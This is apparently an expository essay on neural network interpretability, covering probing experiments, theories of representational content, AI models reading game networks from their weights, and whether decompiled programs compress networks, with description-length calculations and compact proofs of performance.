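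The control may not rule out that the activations simply store the final grids, which are in the model's prompt and show where the robot ends up under the original rules. Storing them would help a probe predict the original states more than the altered ones, even if the model had not worked out any state in between. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the activations recording only the starting grids and instructions than against their recording the whole prompt.

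Jin and Rinard also report signs that the model encodes what it is about to write. The two-layer probe predicted the robot's state two instructions ahead with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that repeats the true current state. One instruction ahead, the probe did worse than the baseline, with 79.2% against 83.9%. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because it had to infer the current state from the activations while the baseline was given it. Even so, a lead of 1.7 points is weak evidence of planning.

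The researchers call their control an intervention, but it changes the probe's targets and leaves the model's activations alone. It therefore bears on Harding's information condition and does not test use. (*Latent Causal Probing* (2024) later took a formal approach to probing, based on causal models of the data.)

An experiment on the board game Othello tested whether a network uses the information that probes find in it. As Jin and Rinard recount, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer on records of games, used probes to find the state of the board in its activations, and then edited those activations. The network then generated moves consistent with the edited board. This is much better evidence that the board matters to the network, but it does not fully settle what the activations represent. Changing the board also changes which moves are legal, and Vafa and colleagues found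 signs that such networks group positions by their legal next moves.

### What role and history add

According to functional-role theories, the content of a state depends on what produces it and what it affects. On this view, causal abstraction provides direct evidence about content. The four Breakout units represent a landing column partly because the network computes their values from the ball and its trail, then combines them with the paddle's position to choose a move. The lookup table contains no state with that role.

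But if only roles inside the network count, the theory doesn't settle whether a state represents a ball or a puck, because every unit plays the same role in both games. Harding describes two ways to deal with this. One adds a separate account of what the states refer to, such as one based on causal links to things in the world. The other extends the roles beyond the network, so that what a state represents depends partly on which game supplies the inputs and receives the moves.

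On history-based theories, what a state represents depends on how it came to be there. Nicholas Shea's version, as Harding presents it, requires that the state carry information that helps explain how the system performs a task, and that selection or learning has made that performance stable. A network trained on Breakout and then moved to the hockey game would still represent balls, at least at first. The theory accounts naturally for error, because a state can fail to track what training shaped it to track. It also implies that two networks with identical weights could represent different things, and no test of their weights or outputs would reveal the difference.

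Astra's network raises a further difficulty because no training on the game shaped its weights. A supporter of this approach would presumably count Astra's design as the network's history. Language models are also difficult cases because they go through several stages of training with different goals and perform tasks that nobody explicitly trained them to do.

Even if we know the network's history, we may not know what the unit represents. Suppose someone draws a false trail to the right of a ball that is moving right. The unit switches on, and the paddle goes the wrong way. The unit is wrong if it represents the ball's direction, but if it represents the trail's position, it is right and the board is misleading. The ball's direction and the trail's position nearly always went together in the games for which Astra designed the network, so its history doesn't clearly favour either interpretation.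 Harding notes that some followers of history-based theories usually deny that an uncooperative environment can cause misrepresentation.

Harding avoids choosing between theories by letting the researcher specify the task. If the task is playing Breakout, correcting the direction unit improves the move, so the unit counts as misrepresenting the direction. This is a sensible standard for decompilation, as long as researchers name the task when they make a claim about a variable's content.

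### Reading networks for unfamiliar games

Takehi and colleagues tested whether Astra could tell what a trained network was for by reading its weights. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra correctly named four games (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway) without tools or a list of candidates. Goworek and colleagues repeated the test three times with both Astra and Opus 5.5. Both models named every game correctly, and both fell to chance when the weights were shuffled.

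This shows that the models were reading the weights, but not how much they understood. The inputs came with labels for the agent, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Training also leaves a picture of the board in the first layer, because the weights from a cell that is never occupied keep their small initial values. Sean Goedecke showed that people can also see this picture in a simple heatmap.

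Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games that were not in the original test, two of which they designed themselves, and asked Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed | Name it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by choosing "do nothing" | the nine holes, some of them dangerous | that "do nothing" hits the mole | the right one, in all three runs |
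| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that fires at it | the moving hazards, the target on the bottom row and the useless "up" action | that the ship fires the hazards | Frogger, in all three runs |
| A shooter on the middle row fires up and down at targets | the layout, and in one run the shooting | that missed shots wrap around the board, and in two runs the shooting | Asterix-like in two runs, a "two-directional shooting gallery" in one |

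Astra recovered the layout every time but mostly missed how the games worked. In the one run that identified the shooting, it reasoned that since the agent never leaves its row, "up" and "down" must do something other than move it, and put its confidence at 64%. The team had also shown Astra an earlier Whac-A-Mole network, which had less training and relied on only six holes. Astra listed the six holes correctly but mistook the game for a treasure hunt.

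A response-level test would catch some of these mistakes. Astra concluded that the Whac-A-Mole player avoids "do nothing" because the network gave that action the lowest constant. But a network that plays the game well has to choose "do nothing" when it reaches a mole, so a program based on Astra's interpretation would probably return the wrong move in that case.

The asteroid game is different, because the network only has to dodge the bullets and reach the ship. The right moves could be the same even if the bullets came from somewhere else. Astra described the task almost exactly (descend, steer around moving hazards and reach a moving target) but called it Frogger, a game about a frog crossing a busy road. A program could call the asteroid `frog` and the bullets `cars` and still match the network on every board. Goworek and colleagues leave open whether Astra fell back on a familiar game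 or the layout resembles Frogger, but in either case the name does not follow from the function the network computes.

Names in a decompiled Breakout program may come from the reader in the same way. In the main experiment, the decompilers had the game's rules, which supplied "ball" and "paddle". Without the rules, Opus 5.5 still named the ball, its trail and the paddle, perhaps because it recognised a famous game. The names happen to be correct, but the program would have matched the same moves with different names.

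A simple experiment could test where the variable names come from by giving one decompiler the weights with a description of Breakout and another the same weights with a description of the hockey game. If both wrote equivalent code but named the variables after the game in their description, the weights would have determined the code but not the names, which would have come from the descriptions.

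## When does a program compress the whole network?

Every neural network that runs on a computer has an equivalent program, because a programmer can write out its arithmetic step by step, as program C does for the tiny network. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto, 2023) translates networks into programs that use only true-or-false variables instead of numbers. The translation covers networks with rounded (floating-point) numbers and activation functions built from polynomial pieces, such as ReLUs. For a fixed number format and fixed limits on the activation functions, the program's size grows at most in proportion to the number of units and connections.

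They also prove that, conversely, a program of this kind can be converted into a network whose number of units is at most proportional to the program's size. A large network with a very short equivalent program therefore also has a very small equivalent network. Some equivalent program always exists, so the value of finding one depends on how long it is and how much of the network it preserves.

### Outputs, function and computation

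A network's answers on a fixed sample are the easiest thing to compress, because a table of those answers is enough. A program that compresses the complete function has to give the network's answer on every input in the domain, and a table is usually far too long for that. To compress the internal computation, the program must also reproduce the intermediate results that lead to the answers. Program A, for instance, always matches the tiny network's choice of action but has no intermediate results.

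Some interpretability researchers state the last goal in terms of description length. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats an explanation as a message that should convey what a network does in as few bits as possible, with enough detail to reconstruct each component it explains. That is hard to measure directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a method that looks for a short description of the weights that matter on a given input, but describes this as only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

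### The cost of mistakes

A program can compress a network without matching it perfectly, as long as a list of corrections repairs the mismatches. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts the cost of both. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) writes it as

$$L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe a model $M$, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to describe the data $D$ for someone who already has the model. Here the model is the program and the data are the network's answers.

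Suppose that a network sorts images into ten classes, and that a program gives the same answer on 9,000 of 10,000 images. The corrections must first say which 1,000 images the program gets wrong. With $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, this takes about

$$10{,}000 \times H(0.1) \approx 4{,}690 \text{ bits}.$$

For each of those images, the network gave one of the nine answers that the program did not, and specifying which one takes another $1{,}000 \times \log_2 9 \approx 3{,}170$ bits. The corrections take about 7,860 bits in total. Listing all 10,000 answers without a program would take up to $10{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 33{,}220$ bits, so the program saves space only if it is shorter than about 25,360 bits, or roughly 3,200 characters of plain text.

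The cost of corrections grows with the number of inputs, while the network's weights stay the same size:

| Agreement | Corrections for 10,000 inputs | Corrections for 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7,860 bits | 786,000 bits |
| 99% | 1,125 bits | 112,500 bits |
| 99.9% | 146 bits | 14,600 bits |

The Breakout network has 20,486 weights, which take 655,552 bits at 32 bits each. If a program agrees with the network on 90% of a million inputs, correcting the rest takes more space than that. If the domain is all $2^{600}$ possible boards, each exception takes 600 bits to identify the board and about 2.3 bits to pick the right move from the other five, so about 1,090 exceptions would fill as much space as the whole network. To compress the network over this domain, a program has to be almost perfect, or its mistakes have to follow a pattern that a few more lines of code can describe.

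### A network that is mostly zeros

The figure of 655,552 bits is easy to beat, because Astra's Breakout network can be compressed without decompiling it. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero. Recording their positions takes about 4,900 bits and storing their values at 16 bits each takes 13,040, for a total of about 18,000 bits, one thirty-sixth of the original. The weights go up to 1,000, so if they are whole numbers, the usual 16-bit format stores them exactly, as it does every whole number up to 2,048.

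A decompiled program should therefore have to be shorter than 18,000 bits, or about 2,250 characters of plain text, to count as compressing the network. Goworek and colleagues do not report the length of the programs that matched the network's 49,189 moves, so it is unclear whether those programs are short enough. Even a longer program might be much easier to read than a list of 815 weights and their positions.

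The number of non-zero weights in a network does not reliably measure how many bits it takes to write the network down. As *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out, a network could in principle store an entire text as the digits of a single weight. The network would look extremely sparse, but writing down that weight would take as many bits as the text.

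### Why agreement can't identify the shortest program

Adding a thousand unused lines to a program changes none of its outputs, so a test that compares only outputs cannot distinguish the padded version from the original. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces its outputs requires ruling out every shorter program. There are about $2^{18{,}000}$ possible programs of up to 18,000 bits, and some may take a very long time to run.

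No algorithm can find, for every list of answers, the length of the shortest program that produces it. If one could, a program shorter than a million bits could use it to search through all possible lists in order and print the first one that no program under a million bits can produce. That is a contradiction, because the program doing the search would itself produce the list. Researchers can show that a program is shorter than some other description, but rarely that it is the shortest possible.

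A program's length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for Astra's strategy, the Breakout program would be one word long. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) compares sending an explanation of a network's activations to sending source code along with the compiler needed to run it. A fair measure of length has to include any compiler or library made for the purpose, unless the language is fixed before anyone looks at the network.

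### From a Transformer to three lines of code

Huang and colleagues start with an exact program for a trained Transformer and then shorten it. They write the program in D-RASP, a version of RASP. One operation scores how much each position in a string should draw on each earlier position, and another uses those scores to average information across positions. Other operations apply a function at each position separately or turn a variable into scores for the next symbol.

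The method works as follows:

1. Replace each layer normalisation with a fixed linear operation. Layer normalisation rescales the activations at each position by their own spread, which would otherwise tie all the variables together. If the replacement leaves the outputs unchanged, a theorem guarantees a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs as the Transformer.
2. Give every path that information can take through the network its own variable, so that the variables stay readable, for example as counts of symbols.
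3. Remove lines that have little effect on the output. An optimiser adjusts a gate for each part of the program, balancing a penalty for keeping parts against a penalty for changing the network's predictions.
4. Where possible, replace the remaining learned functions and tables of numbers with simple ones from a library, such as "select the positions that hold the same symbol".
5. Accept the program if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of a random sample of inputs.

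The exact program can be very long. Each attention head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the program then doubles the number of variables by processing each one separately. With four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The four heads in the fourth layer each compare every pair of the 2,000 variables from below, which alone takes $4 \times 2{,}000^2$, or 16 million, lines. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. The method prunes in stages to avoid writing out all of these lines. Pruning reduced both programs to three lines of the same kind, which calculate how often each character occurs, convert those frequencies to scores and output the character with the highest score.

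### Which networks had short programs?

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only for networks that still worked on the longer strings, because a network that fails on those strings may rely on many special cases.

The results mostly fit the expectation that the method succeeds when a network generalises. On eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, at least one network handled longer strings, and the method found programs for all of those networks. It failed on every algorithmic network that did not generalise. The other 17 tasks each required a network to identify which symbols may come next in strings that follow a formal rule. The network generalised on 14 of these tasks, and the method succeeded on nine of the 14. It failed on the three tasks where the network did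 not generalise.

Depth doesn't explain the difference. A two-layer network for copying strings without repeated symbols correctly copied 99.1% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols, and the method decompiled it. A larger four-layer network copied short strings perfectly but got all of these longer strings wrong, and the method failed to decompile it.

The link between generalising and being decompilable was weaker when the team trained ten networks for each algorithmic task from different random starting points. On a task that interleaved three strings, two networks could be decompiled even though they did not generalise. On another copying task, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. The team also took six networks that were nearly perfect on short strings and bad on long ones, and required the program to match them only on short strings. Three of them could then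 be decompiled. The other three still could not, although their outputs on short strings were almost always right.

Those last three cases show the difference between a network's function and its computation. If a network gives the right answer on nearly every short string, any short program for the task will match it on those strings. The same is true of a network that recognised strings without three zeros in a row. It was right on all tested strings, and a programmer could write that rule in one line, but the method found no program because layer normalisation played too large a part. The method therefore could not simplify the network's computation, even though a short program gives the same answers on the tested strings.

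### What pruning discards

Only the program before pruning is guaranteed to compute the network's function. The 90% threshold lets the pruned program differ from the network on up to one input in ten. This is stricter than requiring 90% agreement on individual predictions, because an input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every scored position. But there are more than $10^{45}$ strings of 150 zeros and ones, so if the program were wrong on a tenth of them in no particular pattern, there would be too many corrections to list.

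On the algorithmic tasks, a match also requires only the same top prediction, so the pruned program can give that prediction a different probability. The program may also omit backup routes that the network uses when something disturbs the main one. A readable account of the main mechanism may justify these losses, but they mean that the three-line programs compress the network's usual behaviour and may not capture its full function.

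Counting lines also understates a program's length. A single D-RASP line can contain a table with a number for every pair of symbols. The sorting task uses 150 symbols, so one table holds at least 22,500 numbers, although a simple pattern may describe most of them. The sorting program also keeps a learned function that no entry in the library could replace. Huang and colleagues worked out what this function does by examining its outputs on sample inputs, but a full description of the program in bits would still have to include the function.

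The tests also don't establish whether the program and the network agree on longer strings. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that two Transformers with fixed precision agree on all strings if they agree exactly on every string up to a certain length. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the length needed for such a guarantee can be exponential. A 90% match on a sample would not meet the condition at any length.

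### Replacing parts of a language model

For large language models, researchers have so far replaced only parts of the network with programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a Transformer draws on at each position. They showed another language model examples of a head's attention pattern and asked it for a Python program that would predict the pattern from the text. They then chose the best-matching program for each head from the whole library.

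Replacing 30 to 40% of the heads in this way did not significantly reduce the models' scores on six question-answering benchmarks. With 25% replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a 16% rise adds about 0.21 bits per token when the model's predictions are used to encode text.

The programs replace only the attention patterns of 30 to 40% of heads. These patterns determine which positions each head copies information from. The weights that determine what information to copy remain, as do all the other layers. In GPT-2 small, the weights that compute the patterns for 40% of the heads are less than 5% of the model's 124 million. A strict count of the programs' bits would also have to include spaCy and NLTK, two language-analysis libraries that the programs can call.

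The unchanged benchmark scores are weak evidence that the programs are right, because deleting the same heads often did about as well. The scores for the two methods were nearly the same until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. Many heads attend mostly to the first token and seem to contribute little, so almost any replacement for them would score about as well. Perplexity is a more sensitive measure, and on it the programs did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter of the heads were replaced. Programs from the wrong category did far worse than either, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced. Hayes and colleagues have good evidence that many of their programs capture something useful about attention.

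In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) replaced a different part of a language model, the MLP layers, which process each position separately. They fitted formulas to the inputs and outputs of one to seven layers. The resulting models ran 2 to 19% faster and used up to 18.7% less graphics memory, but their predictions got worse. Most of the decline came from reducing the number of dimensions before fitting the formulas, and the formulas themselves added little. The savings are real, but the resulting models compute a different function from the original.

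### Short explanations with guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs without running the network on each one. Unlike a solver's search for a counterexample, this method relies on the proof writer's understanding of the network to decide which cases a computer needs to check.

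"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small Transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. Their average accuracy over all $64^4$, or 16.8 million, inputs was 99.92%.

One shorter proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers, and uses the explanation to extend the result to the rest. Whatever the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes to have the most harmful values possible. The less computation a proof uses, the more it has to rely on such assumptions:

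| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Analyse attention and copying separately | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to skip further cases | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about four million times less computation than running the network on every input, and still guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. The right answer in this task is always what the one-line program `max(numbers)` returns, so accuracy is also behavioural fidelity. The proof therefore guarantees that this program matches the network on at least 95.3% of all inputs.

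To match one of these same networks on every input, the one-line program needs a list of corrections covering the network's mistakes. A network with the average accuracy makes about 13,400 mistakes. Locating them takes about 157,000 bits and recording the network's answers takes about 80,000, for a total of 237,000. The network's 8,320 weights take 266,240 bits at 32 bits each, so the program with its corrections is about a tenth shorter, at least if only the network's top answer has to match. If 16 bits per weight were enough, the network would take only 133,120 bits and would be the shorter description. However, the corrections might shrink a good deal if the mistakes follow a pattern.

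Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better bounds, and that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network. Their main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose ten parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.3. A proof that doesn't establish how the errors combine has to allow for a total of 1.

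Later work has improved the method but has not yet extended it to a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues used a more detailed explanation of networks trained on group operations, such as modular addition, to obtain a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. It also describes a way to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that represents the activations in many layers as combinations of shared features. In principle, this removes the need to write each proof by hand.

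Accumulating errors are again the difficulty. In the crosscoder proof, each layer can multiply the previous layer's error and then add its own. If every layer doubled the error and added 0.01, the error bound would exceed 10 after ten layers. For a small language model trained on children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

### Tasks without an obvious short program

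Recognising handwriting has no obvious program, unlike finding the largest of four numbers. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that classifies handwritten digits, without tools or access to the images. The three networks it wrote averaged 49.6% accuracy on 10,000 test images. Their first layers detected strokes, loops and regions of ink, and their second layers compared the results with several hand-designed versions of each digit. The networks recognised most zeros and ones but only about a fifth of the nines.

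A network with the same layers, trained on 60,000 images, reached 96.7% accuracy. A template classifier, which compares each new image with the average image of each digit, reached 82.0%. The template classifier would be a poor compression of the trained network, even though it needs only a few lines of code and a table of 7,840 numbers, while the network has 26,506 weights. Their accuracies imply that the two disagree on at least 14.7% of the test images, and the corrections for all other possible images would be unmanageable.

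The experiment doesn't test whether the trained network has a short program. Astra had to produce weights for a fixed set of layers in a single reply, without having seen the images, so its score measures how well it could turn general knowledge of digits into weights. Nobody asked it to decompile the trained network, and a programmer with the images, the weights and more time might find something much better. The experiment also measured accuracy on the digits, while a program that compresses the trained network would have to reproduce its mistakes. The team ran only one task of this kind.

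There are still reasons to expect long programs for some networks. Fewer than $2^k$ programs are shorter than $k$ bits, so most functions that take $k$ bits to specify have no shorter program. But this count doesn't identify those functions, and training doesn't pick functions at random. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program for a whole language model is unlikely, because the training text is so varied. A program that matched such a model would also need to contain the facts the model has learned, though the model may still use short programs for particular tasks.

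An ordinarily trained Breakout network shows how misleading appearances can be. It uses nearly all of its 20,486 weights, so it looks much harder to compress than Astra's. But a program could contain the game's source code, the training algorithm and the random seed, and use them to train the network again before running it. If the computer's arithmetic is exactly reproducible, the result is the same network. Such a program would probably take less than the 82 kilobytes that the weights occupy. (For the digit network this would not work, because the program would have to include the training images, which take up far more space than the weights.)

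The program ends by running the original network, so it would reproduce the internal computation as well as the outputs and meet even the stronger definition of full program compression. But it might need 500 million training steps before its first move, and reading it would not show how the network determines where to put the paddle. If compression is meant to help people understand a network, the program has to run in a reasonable time and have steps that a person can follow, as well as being limited in length.
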